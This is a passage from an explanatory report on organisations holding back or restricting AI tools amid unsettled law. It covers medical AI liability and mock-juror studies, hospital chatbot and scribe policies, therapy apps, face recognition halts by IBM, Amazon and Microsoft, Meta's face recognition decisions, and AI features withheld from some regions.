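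A doctor can be sued for following AI advice or for ignoring it. Suppose a tool recommends five times the usual dose of a cancer drug. If the doctor follows it and the patient is poisoned, the patient's lawyer will say the doctor abandoned accepted practice because a computer suggested it. If the doctor rejects the recommendation and the cancer spreads, the lawyer will ask why the hospital bought a tool that its doctor ignored.

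Legal scholars quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* concluded that the safest way to use medical AI is to confirm what the doctor already planned to do. They acknowledged that this limits its value, since AI can improve care only where it disagrees with the doctor. One physician interviewed for *It's still 100% on me* (2026) similarly said that departing from guidelines on a tool's advice carries the same legal risk as departing from them on a colleague's.

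Greater liability may lead doctors to use AI more. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate and too much when it is high. A doctor who fears a lawsuit enough may want AI to confirm even an obvious diagnosis.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

With so few real verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses, having excluded the rest mostly for failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with an AI system that recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard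 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient always came to harm. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included the doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case.

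| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

In every group, the doctor who rejected standard advice did worst. That doctor had gone against both the AI and normal practice. Rejecting nonstandard advice gave no protection, even though the patient then received the normal dose. In 2020, Americans rated the doctor who accepted the unusual dose slightly higher than the one who rejected it. This contradicts the scholars' prediction that the law would punish doctors for following nonstandard AI advice.

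But the effect was much smaller in the repeat study. Averaged over both kinds of advice, following the AI raised American ratings by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 in 2023. Public attitudes may have changed, or the difference may come from the new sample and reworded question. Among the German public, giving standard care mattered more than following the AI.

These ratings also provide little evidence about whether a hospital should buy the tool, because the hospital already used it in every version of the story. Both teams note that they did not test the decision to adopt it.

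Bernstein and colleagues (2025) did include a radiologist who had no AI. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, they gave 652 people a case about a missed brain bleed and another 682 a case about a missed lung cancer. In both, the patient or the family sued the radiologist. They randomly assigned participants to one of five versions and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Participants who answered no sided with the patient.

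| What participants read | Sided with patient, brain bleed | Sided with patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists who overrode a correct AI faced a greater risk of liability than those who missed the same finding without AI. Bernstein suggested in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Jurors might also reason, more soundly, that if software could find the bleed, it was probably visible and a careful radiologist might have seen it.

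Telling participants about false alarms removed the penalty in the brain case but did much less in the cancer case. A defence lawyer would want to present the error rate, but a hospital can supply it only if the vendor has disclosed it or the hospital has measured it. The AMA wants laws requiring AI companies to disclose performance data.

Despite the penalty for disagreeing with AI, a hospital could lose fewer lawsuits by using it. Suppose a hospital's radiologists would miss 100 brain bleeds without AI, every patient would sue, and the table's percentages were the chances of losing. The hospital would lose about 56 cases. If it bought software that flagged 80 of those bleeds, and the radiologists acted on 70 of the flags, it would lose about 17 cases. These would be about 7 of the 10 in which the radiologists overrode the software and 10 of the 20 in which both they and the software missed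 the bleed. The software would increase the hospital's losses only if the radiologists ignored at least 64 of its 80 correct flags. This leaves out the cost of false alarms, and a record of the AI's warning might encourage more patients to sue. Even so, the experiment is a better argument for taking the warnings seriously than for banning the software.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes an experiment in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who overrode a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had first read the scan without AI and then again with it. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions. Penn State announced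 the study's publication in *Nature Health* in March 2026.

None of these participants heard opposing experts or argued with fellow jurors, and most real malpractice claims settle before trial. They also could not blame the AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gave 199 Americans that option in two scenarios involving generative AI, and about a third put some of the fault on the AI system. When told that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, participants often moved that blame to the victim and the person using the AI. If jurors did the same in a hospital case, the patient might receive less money and the doctor might have to pay a larger share of it.

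### What hospitals blocked and what they allowed

Starting in 2023, many hospitals blocked public chatbots such as ChatGPT on their networks or told staff not to use them. That May, the South Metropolitan Health Service in Perth, Australia, found that some of its doctors were using ChatGPT to write medical notes. Its chief executive, Paul Forden, told staff at its five hospitals to stop, because the service had no assurance that patients' information would stay confidential.

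In the United States, much of this was compliance. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals to have a contract with any outside company that handles identifiable patient information on their behalf. The public version of ChatGPT came without one, so doctors could not lawfully paste in patient records. But hospitals that blocked the whole site also stopped managers from using it to draft staff rotas, which HIPAA does not forbid. That part was over-compliance, although blocking a website is much easier than checking what thousands of employees type into it.

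Hospitals could end these blocks without waiting for a court or legislature. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston introduced GPT4DFCI, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that ran inside the hospital's secure systems. Under the policy it described in 2024, staff could use the tool for research and administration but not for direct clinical care, and they remained responsible for checking its output. The private version solved the confidentiality problem. It is less clear whether unsettled law explains the ban on clinical use, because a chatbot that sometimes invents facts is a medical danger regardless of the law.

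Hospitals have been more permissive with AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In 2024, Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, offered one supplier's scribe across 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. Patients had to consent, and doctors had to review the draft before it entered the record. In England, the National Health Service issued guidance on scribes in April 2025. Two months later, it warned hospitals and general practices against using products that did not meet its safety and data standards.

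The AMA's 2026 survey suggests that such conditions are more typical than bans. In it, 81% of physicians said they used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* reports that nearly 1,700 physicians responded in January and February, with an average of 2.3 uses each. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care.

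These figures are weak evidence about the riskiest uses, because a doctor who uses AI to summarise research still decides what to do with the summary. They also don't show what hospitals permit, since a doctor can open a chatbot on a private phone. Physicians remained worried about liability and ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2026).

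The closest thing to a current hold is on AI agents. Anderson told Tanner in October 2026 that health systems and leading AI companies were in a "standoff" over who would control the agents and be responsible for them. Hospitals were especially afraid that an agent would leave their protected systems and expose patients' records. If hospitals are keeping agents out until somebody settles who is liable, that is a hold, but a contract could end it as well as a statute. Anderson saw a possible sign of this in Utah, where the company Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance while it tests AI-assisted prescription renewals.

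### Recorded consultations

AI scribes have created a more immediate legal problem for hospitals. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital group, alleging that it had used an AI scribe to record his appointment without his consent and that his medical record falsely stated he had agreed. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording, and people recorded illegally can claim $5,000 for each violation. The complaint estimated that the system had recorded more than 100,000 patients. If a court accepted that estimate and awarded each patient $5,000, damages would exceed $500m, although class actions usually settle for far less than the maximum.

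By November 2026, several lawsuits had raised consent and privacy questions about sharing recorded conversations with outside companies, according to MedCity News' *Artificial Intelligence Coverage*. A California hospital that asks permission before recording is obeying a law much older than AI scribes. In most states, one participant's consent is enough, so a hospital there that asks every patient may be doing more than the recording law requires. For a large health system, one strict rule is probably cheaper than teaching staff each state's law.

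Malpractice insurers generally advise doctors to tell patients about the AI scribe, document their consent and read the draft before signing it. If the scribe lists a drug that the patient stopped taking years ago, a doctor who signs the note adopts the mistake. Insurers also advise practices to decide how long to keep the audio, which either side could use as evidence in a lawsuit.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who studied lawyers' advice on medical AI, told Stanford Medicine that she had not found lawyers telling clients to avoid it. But they were warning clients strongly about liability, and she feared that the warnings would stop hospitals from doing things that could help patients.

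### Woebot's closure and the Illinois therapy law

A hospital has licensed doctors to review what its AI produces, but a therapy app often doesn't, so it first faces the question of whether it may legally offer treatment at all. In the United States, software intended to treat a disorder is generally a medical device and needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An app that promises only to support "wellness" usually doesn't need it. States separately decide who may practise as a therapist.

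Woebot, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, shut down on 30 June 2025 after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation. People scripted Woebot's replies. The company wanted to use newer language models, but Darcy also said that the FDA had not worked out how to regulate them.

Keeping those models out of Woebot until the FDA decided would have been a hold, but closing the app was not, because the company named no event that would bring it back and the need for authorisation was already clear. Unsettled rules still contributed to the closure. A large company can shelve a product and live on its other income while it waits, but a start-up has to keep paying its staff. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the FDA was still considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Woebot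 might therefore have had to wait at least another sixteen months.

Illinois settled part of the question in August 2025 by banning AI therapy. Under the law as signed, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. They can use AI for administrative work, and for recording or transcribing sessions if the client consents in writing. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

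Some apps then blocked users in Illinois. Slingshot AI withdrew its chatbot Ash and urged people there to complain to their legislators. A company whose app offers therapy is complying with the law when it leaves, even if it dislikes the law. But the law exempts self-help materials without defining exactly where self-help ends and therapy begins. A company that withdrew an app for breathing exercises and mood diaries because it couldn't tell whether the app counted as therapy would be placing a hold. Other companies faced the same uncertainty but stayed in Illinois, risking fines while they waited for the law to become clearer.

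### What caution costs patients

*Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) argued that exaggerated fears of liability can make hospitals too cautious about AI. Older software that helped clinicians make decisions has prevented injuries and malpractice claims, so a hospital that refuses new tools may be harming patients. Those patients would rarely sue, because few would know that a tool the hospital didn't buy could have prevented the harm.

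The case is also plausible for therapy apps, since many people cannot afford a therapist or find one with an open appointment. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, participants with depression reported that their symptoms fell by 51% on average. People who lost access to Woebot or Ash did not necessarily get a human therapist, and some may have turned to general-purpose chatbots, which were not designed for therapy.

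Defenders of the restrictions can reply that the Therabot researchers monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, which a cheap app may not do. The researchers also compared Therabot with a waiting list, not with a therapist. A licensed therapist who harms a client can lose their licence, while a client harmed by an app may have no recourse beyond its terms of service. These are good arguments for supervision, but they don't justify removing an app that works well when supervised.

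Patients seem to lose little from the conditions on AI scribes. Kaiser's doctors in northern California estimated that scribes had saved them 15,791 hours over about 2.6 million consultations, or 22 seconds each. Asking for consent might take up much of that time, but a hospital that skipped the question would take a large legal risk to save very little time.

Radiology is a harder case, because fear of liability there can also lead to unnecessary care. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), Bernstein says that radiologists might order unneeded follow-up scans to avoid contradicting an AI. If half of the AI's alarms are false, as in his experiment, half of the patients sent for scans by a radiologist who follows every alarm will be healthy. Reading each scan twice might reassure a jury with less burden on patients, if the hospital has enough radiologists.

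## Facial recognition halted until rules arrive

In June 2020, Amazon and Microsoft each refused to supply face recognition to American police and said they were waiting for the US government to regulate it. Hospitals have lifted some of their own restrictions by buying a safer product or signing a better contract, but these refusals were tied to government action. Congress has still not passed a general law on face recognition, so they show what can happen to a restriction when the rules it depends on don't arrive.

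Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a template or faceprint, and compares it with other faceprints. A phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored faceprint. Police usually want to identify a stranger, so they may compare a face with millions of others. In a search that large, an innocent person may well look like a match.

### Three companies in four days

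IBM acted first. On 8 June, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, it told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. Chief executive Arvind Krishna wrote that IBM opposed using any such technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*).

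Krishna offered to work with Congress on police reform, but IBM's exit was a withdrawal on stated principle, not a pause until Congress acted. IBM continued to support clients who already used its software, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Its promise also covered only "general-purpose" facial recognition. In 2023, IBM took a contract from the UK Home Office for a system that matches faces and fingerprints for police and immigration staff, and said this was consistent with its promise.

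Amazon announced its one-year halt on the Wednesday. It explained the timing by saying that "in recent days, Congress appears ready to take on this challenge" (Fortune, 2020). Activists and researchers had long complained that facial recognition software was less accurate on women and people of colour.

On Thursday, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company did not sell face recognition to US police departments and would not until there was a national law. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre collected press reports of both announcements. By its own account, Microsoft had no existing police sales to give up, so its promise was easier to keep than Amazon's. The promise did not cover police in other countries. Microsoft also barred use by or for US police departments in the terms of its Azure face recognition service, and does not appear to have lifted that ban.

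Microsoft's condition for lifting its restriction was more precise than Amazon's, but most of the laws likely to pass couldn't meet it because it required a national law. Washington, Microsoft's home state, had adopted a statute on government use of face recognition that March with Microsoft's support, but the statute didn't qualify.

Amazon hoped for "appropriate rules", but it isn't clear which rules would have qualified. House Democrats had just proposed a police reform bill that would have limited federal officers' use of face recognition and banned it on their body cameras. The House passed the bill twice, but it never passed the Senate. If it had become law, Amazon would still have had to decide whether rules mainly for federal officers were enough to justify resuming sales to a county sheriff.

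### What Amazon's halt covered

Amazon's one-year halt was due to end on 10 June 2021, but on 18 May the company extended it indefinitely. Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium* reported that a spokesperson declined to explain why, and noted that federal rules had not passed and did not appear close. The ACLU (2021), a civil liberties group that had campaigned against the sales to police since 2018, welcomed the extension but wanted governments to end police use of face recognition from any company.

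Amazon probably extended the halt because police seem to have been a very small part of its business, and selling to them again would have brought back the protests. The value of waiting for rules does little to explain the extension, since by May 2021 Amazon had little reason to expect them soon. Lawsuits were probably a lesser worry, because the Illinois biometric statute exempts contractors working for state or local government, and people who are wrongly arrested usually sue the police.

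In January 2024, the news site FedScoop found Rekognition on a US Justice Department list of AI projects. Under the name Project Tyr, the FBI was customising the software to search lawfully acquired images and videos for "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information". Many readers took the entry to mean that Amazon had broken its promise.

Amazon called that false. In Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, a spokesperson said the halt applied to police departments' use of the "face comparison feature in connection with criminal investigations". This was narrower than the 2020 blog post, which had announced a halt on "police use" of Amazon's face recognition technology. Under the spokesperson's description, police could still use Rekognition's other features, and could compare faces when looking for a missing person.

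Amazon narrowed its promise within about two weeks of announcing it, in terms of service that few people who read the announcement would open. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of the terms and found no mention of the halt on 24 June 2020, but found the "criminal investigations" wording on 26 June. Amazon therefore did not make up the narrower version in 2024 to excuse the FBI project.

On the published facts, Amazon was probably right that Project Tyr didn't break the halt. Rekognition has separate functions for recognising objects and for analysing faces, and customers need separate permissions to use them. The FBI could search thousands of hours of seized video for guns without comparing any faces. But outsiders can't confirm that this is all it did, and the FBI declined to comment. Amazon replied to the magazine's questions without saying whether the halt covered federal agencies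 or whether it had restricted the FBI's access to the face functions. If the FBI doesn't count as a "police department", it could compare faces without Amazon breaking its word.

Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleged in a UK lawsuit that the company had sold Rekognition services to British law enforcement and, indirectly, face recognition to Russia. Amazon denied breaking its moratorium, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. In October 2025, Biometric Update reported that critics complained Amazon had never fully disabled the capability. Amazon doesn't appear to have announced an end to the halt by December 2026, so it has been open-ended for more than five years, and the public still has little way to check whether Amazon is observing it.

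### The laws that did pass

Cities moved much faster than Congress. When Amazon extended its halt, the ACLU listed fifteen cities, along with Virginia and Vermont, that had prohibited police use of face recognition. By November 2021, close to 20 cities had banned government use, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. About half of the cities on the ACLU's list had acted before June 2020, so the movement began before the company halts.

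| Place | Adopted | Rule for police |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | Ban |
| Washington State | March 2020 | Allowed, with public reports and usually a warrant for tracking people |
| Boston | June 2020 | Ban |
| Vermont | October 2020 | Ban until the legislature allows it |
| Virginia | 2021 | Ban on local police use without the legislature's approval; conditional permission from 2022 |
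| European Union | 2024 | Ban on live identification in public places, with exceptions, from February 2025 |

Some of these rules did not last. Virginia replaced its ban after a year with a law that lets police use approved software under conditions. New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022, and California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. A company that resumed sales wherever the law became clear would have had to track such changes in each city and state, which may be one reason Microsoft preferred to wait for a national law.

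The EU's AI Act is the largest set of rules to arrive since 2020. It generally forbids police to identify people in public places as they walk past a camera. Governments can allow exceptions, for example to find a kidnapping victim, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or locate a suspect in certain serious crimes. Police may still compare a suspect's photograph with their records afterwards, although the Act treats such systems as high-risk. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras.

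Politicians and campaigners used the company halts as arguments. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, six days after the company announced its halt. Gomez (2020) asked how Amazon would carry it out, and resubmitted questions about Rekognition that he said the company had largely ignored for nearly two years. EDRi (2020), a coalition of 44 European digital rights groups, wrote to IBM that same month to praise its decision, and was pleased that Amazon and Microsoft had followed. It also reminded IBM that the coalition had urged the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance.

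None of this shows that a halt changed the outcome of a vote. Boston's council banned face recognition two weeks after Amazon's announcement, but it had already been considering the ban. The AI Act doesn't mention the American companies' halts. The halts may have helped campaigners by making a ban look less extreme, since companies that sold the technology had conceded that it needed rules. They may also have reduced the pressure on Congress, because the best-known suppliers seemed to have dealt with the problem themselves.

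### Whether the halts bought time, and whether Clearview gained from them

A pause by a few suppliers gives lawmakers more time only if police stop using face recognition in the meantime, and many didn't. Detroit's police, who had installed a system in 2017 at an estimated cost of $1.8m, used face recognition in 117 investigations in 2020, according to Biometric Update. The software had already contributed to the wrongful arrest of a Black man, Robert Williams, which their chief blamed on sloppy detective work. The police introduced new oversight but kept using the technology.

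By early 2026, immigration agents were carrying phones with a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify, according to EFF. The halts therefore did little to hold the technology back until lawmakers were ready, though they may have delayed its use by a few police forces that would have chosen Amazon's version.

Critics often say the halts handed the police market to less scrupulous companies. They usually mean Clearview AI, a New York company that copied billions of photographs from websites without permission and lets police search them. Fight for the Future's *Facebook (?!?!) acknowledges harms of facial recognition* (2021) asked why lawmakers allowed government contracts with Clearview instead of banning the technology.

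By Clearview's own count, more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its product in the year before January 2020, and about 3,100 were using it two years later. But Clearview was already growing quickly before the halts, and its product differed from Amazon's. A police force using Rekognition had to supply the pictures to search, typically its own mugshots. Clearview also supplied the pictures, so it could identify people the police had never arrested. A force might well have bought Clearview's service even if it already had Amazon's.

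A police force that wanted only to search its mugshots could turn to specialist suppliers, such as the one that already served Detroit. These companies probably gained more directly from Amazon's halt, though less visibly. Clearview's total number of customers doesn't show which forces gave up Amazon's software or what they bought instead, and both facts are needed to establish that any rival filled a gap.

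Lawsuits limited Clearview more than the halts did. In 2022, it settled an Illinois suit by agreeing not to sell its face database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. The settlement also barred it from selling to Illinois police for five years, but it could still sell to police elsewhere.

### Facebook deletes a billion templates

Facebook used face recognition on its users' pictures, mainly to suggest names for the people in them. On 2 November 2021, its parent company, Meta, said it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in.

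In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, the company's head of AI, Pesenti (2021), wrote that regulators were "still in the process of providing a clear set of rules". He thought it right to limit the technology to a few uses "amid this ongoing uncertainty", and also cited growing public concern. The post named no law or regulator whose decision would end the restriction, and gave no date for reviewing it.

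The exceptions were for helping people into locked accounts, verifying their identity for financial products and unlocking devices. In each case, the software checks that someone is the person they claim to be. The shutdown ended Facebook's identification of people in photographs, which made its automatic picture descriptions less useful to blind users. The descriptions had named people in about 4% of photos, and afterwards could include only the number of people, not their names.

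Facebook already had to follow rules on face recognition in 2021. In 2019, it had agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5bn over a wide range of privacy complaints, including one that its face recognition settings were deceptive. It had also promised to get users' consent before running face recognition on them. Illinois law required consent too, and in 2020 Facebook had agreed to pay $650m to settle a class action there. At the statute's minimum of $1,000 per violation, that sum would have covered only 650,000 of Facebook's millions of users in the state.

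The Washington Post's *Facebook’s facial recognition decision spurred by regulation, privacy concerns* (2021) gives an account of the decision that differs somewhat from Pesenti's. States, cities and foreign governments were adopting laws to curb face recognition, and a person familiar with internal discussions said some of the company's leaders wanted to get ahead of them. On this account, Facebook expected stricter laws, which gave it a good reason to stop but not necessarily a reason to start again once the new laws were clear.

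After the shutdown, Facebook still faced claims over its earlier use of facial recognition. Texas sued three months later, in February 2022, under a biometric law that only the state's attorney general can enforce. Meta agreed to pay $1.4bn in July 2024, more than twice the Illinois settlement.

Meta could still reverse the decision after deleting the templates, because it kept the photographs and could compute new templates from them if users consented. Pesenti also said that Meta would keep exploring, for its future devices, face recognition that runs on a person's own device without sending face data to a server, and that it would "continue to be public about intended use".

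### The return in smart glasses

Meta considered face recognition for its first smart glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea because of technical difficulties and ethical concerns. The company revived it in early 2025, although the federal government had issued no new rules. The Information connected the change to less aggressive regulators in Washington.

*Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026), a *New York Times* report from February carried by the Oman Observer, describes Meta's plan for a feature known internally as Name Tag. It would identify people in front of the wearer and let Meta's AI assistant tell the wearer about them. Meta was deciding whether it should recognize only the wearer's existing connections or also strangers with public accounts on sites such as Instagram. An internal document from May 2025 proposed launching "during a dynamic political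 environment", when civil society groups likely to attack the company would be busy with other concerns.

In 2021, Meta had cited the lack of clear rules as a reason to stop, whereas the 2025 document cited distracted critics as a reason to go ahead. Meta had also relaxed its internal privacy reviews in January 2025. One of its review directors told colleagues that the change would "push the bounds" of the FTC settlement.

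Waiting had also become less attractive commercially. The maker of Ray-Ban, which produces the glasses with Meta, sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, and Meta expected competition from companies such as OpenAI. Meta told the *Times* that some products with this kind of feature were already on the market. In 2024, two Harvard students had shown that they could identify strangers on the Boston subway by combining Meta's glasses with PimEyes, a commercial face search service. The evidence that someone else filled the gap is clearer here than in the case of Clearview and the police.

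Some blind people would welcome the feature. Meta had planned to offer it first to people attending a conference for the blind but did not do so in 2025. The president of the National Federation of the Blind said he hadn't heard of a specific plan for the 2026 conference but would support one. A version limited to the wearer's friends could restore much of what blind users lost in 2021, with less danger to strangers.

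On 4 June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that Meta had already put much of the system into the glasses' companion app, which was on more than 50 million phones. Meta had never switched the feature on, but the code could turn faces into faceprints, compare them with a database on the phone and store cropped pictures of anyone it didn't recognise. Meta removed nearly all of this code the next day, as WIRED found by examining the new version of the app.

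Meta's communications chief, Andy Stone, said that the company could not answer questions about how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". He also said that Meta had made no final decision, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). More than 70 advocacy groups had by then urged Meta to abandon the plan. Companies often test unfinished features by hiding them in a released app, so the code doesn't prove that Meta had decided to launch the feature. But Meta declined to answer ten questions from WIRED, including whether faceprints would ever reach its servers, which is hard to reconcile with its 2021 promise of openness.

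Three Democratic senators had already quoted the 2021 announcement back to Meta. In a letter of 17 March, they asked how the company would get consent from bystanders and whether it would share biometric data with the police (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Two of them, Edward Markey and Ron Wyden, opened a wider inquiry on 29 October. It concerns allegations that the glasses capture sensitive images without consent and that Meta trains AI on them (Law360, *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*). They gave Meta until 25 November to reply (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). Meta had meanwhile started selling a version of the glasses without cameras (TechSpot, *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras*). Meta doesn't appear to have released Name Tag by early December.

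A court may say more about the legality of facial recognition than Congress does. In September, parents in Illinois and California filed a proposed class action on behalf of their children, alleging that Meta illegally used children's Facebook and Instagram photos for its face recognition software and to train its image generators. They want $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. Meta says the suit has no merit.

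Damages at those rates could be far larger for glasses than they were for photo tagging. If someone wearing the glasses passed 1,000 strangers in Chicago, and a court found that Meta had negligently collected a faceprint from each of them, Meta would owe $1m. Asking users to opt in would not solve the problem, because most of the strangers would never have seen the consent screen.

Meta could argue that it collects nothing because the faceprints stay on the wearer's phone. An Illinois appeal court accepted a similar argument in 2022, ruling that Apple did not possess or collect the fingerprint and face data that people store on their own iPhones. But those people had chosen to store their own data and could delete it, whereas a stranger on the street has no such control. WIRED also reported that the database in Meta's app was set up to receive updates from the company.

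## AI features withheld from some countries and states

Amazon's Ring doorbells can recognise a visitor's face and tell the owner who is at the door. When Amazon launched this feature, called Familiar Faces, in December 2025, press reports said it was available across the United States except in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon. All three have unusually strict laws on face recognition. Ring sells the same doorbell to much the same buyers in Illinois and neighbouring Indiana, so the law probably explains why the feature is missing in Illinois.

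When a company sells a feature in one place but not in another, the restriction is easier to attribute to the law, because the feature evidently works and the company is willing to sell it. When a company stops selling something everywhere, protests or poor sales may have mattered more than the law. Comparisons between continents are less reliable because languages and competitors differ too.

Ring withholds face recognition from its doorbells in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon, but only partly because the law is unsettled. Illinois and Texas require a company to get people's consent before it collects their faceprints, and a courier who rings a doorbell hasn't given any. Amazon, which owns Ring, might argue that the homeowner collects the faceprint, but apart from that question it is obeying laws already in force. Portland's ordinance bans private businesses from using face recognition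 in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels, but exempts private homes. Excluding the whole city therefore seems to go further than the ordinance requires, perhaps because Amazon can't easily tell a house's doorbell from a shop's.

Illinois and Texas together have about 13% of the US population, so a company that withholds a feature from both gives up many potential users. Google kept a similar feature of its Nest cameras out of Illinois but offered it in Texas. Texas sued over it in 2022, and in 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375bn to settle that and other privacy claims.

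### How a company draws the line

Phones and software, unlike doorbells, move around, so a company can check where the device is, usually from its internet connection, or where the customer registered their account. Apple used both checks when it withheld Live Translation, which interprets conversations through AirPods headphones. It blocked only people who were in the EU and also had an EU account, so an American tourist could use the feature in Paris, as could a Parisian visiting New York.

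Meta released Llama, a family of AI models, as files for others to download and run, so it relied on the licence to restrict their use in the EU. From September 2024, Llama's terms gave people living in the EU, and companies based there, no rights to the multimodal versions, which interpret pictures as well as text. Europeans could still use products that someone else had built with these versions. For example, a start-up in Boston could use Llama to make a picture-reading app and sell it in Berlin, where a local start-up could not lawfully make the same app.

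| Feature | Company announces EU gap | EU release | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | May 2023 | July 2023 | New privacy notices and controls |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | June 2024 | April 2025 | More European languages; same law |
| iPhone Mirroring | June 2024 | None by April 2026 | |
| Meta AI | June 2024 | March 2025 | Reduced product; new guidance from regulators |
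| Multimodal Llama | July 2024 | None for Llama 3.2 or Llama 4 at launch | |
| Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Extra engineering by Apple |
| Siri AI on iPhones | June 2026 | None by early December 2026 | |

### Google and Meta under privacy law

Google opened its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, to more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google under the GDPR, said in June that Google had planned to launch there that week without giving it a detailed briefing or an assessment of the risks to people's data. The regulator asked for both. Google launched in the EU in July, under the same GDPR rules, after adding privacy information and controls, and agreed to send the regulator a report three months later.

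In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train its models on public posts by European adults on Facebook and Instagram, at the Irish regulator's request. Meta also withheld its Meta AI assistant from Europeans, though the regulator had not asked it to. It said that without local data it could offer them only a "second-rate experience".

Meta launched its AI assistant in Europe in March 2025, in a text-only version that it had not trained on EU users' data. It could probably have released something like this nine months earlier. During those nine months, Europe's privacy regulators said in an opinion that AI developers might be able to use personal data without consent in some circumstances. This made the law somewhat clearer, and Meta began training on Europeans' posts in May 2025.

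Meta said it withheld multimodal Llama from the EU because the European regulatory environment was "unpredictable". It did not exclude Britain, which had kept almost the same privacy law after leaving the EU. The British regulator had also questioned Meta's training plans in June 2024, but Meta was able to go ahead there that September. The two places therefore differed mostly in how regulators applied the law, which a company can reasonably be unsure about even when the text is identical.

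### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple has withheld more AI features from Europe than Google or Meta, and it blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law. The DMA requires the largest technology companies, called gatekeepers, to give rivals the same access to a phone's functions as their own services. The European Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or about $42bn for Apple based on its 2025 sales. Apple's only DMA fine so far was €500m, over App Store rules.

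In June 2024, Apple said it would not release three features in the EU that year: Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools; iPhone Mirroring, which shows and controls a phone from a Mac; and a screen-sharing tool for helping someone remotely. Apple said the access rules in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) might "force us to compromise the integrity of our products". Fortune (2024), which took those rules to be mainly about messaging, couldn't see what they had to do with a smarter Siri. But the Act also has a wider rule on access to operating systems, and the Commission has since applied it to AI assistants on Google's Android phones, so Apple was right that the law might apply to Siri.

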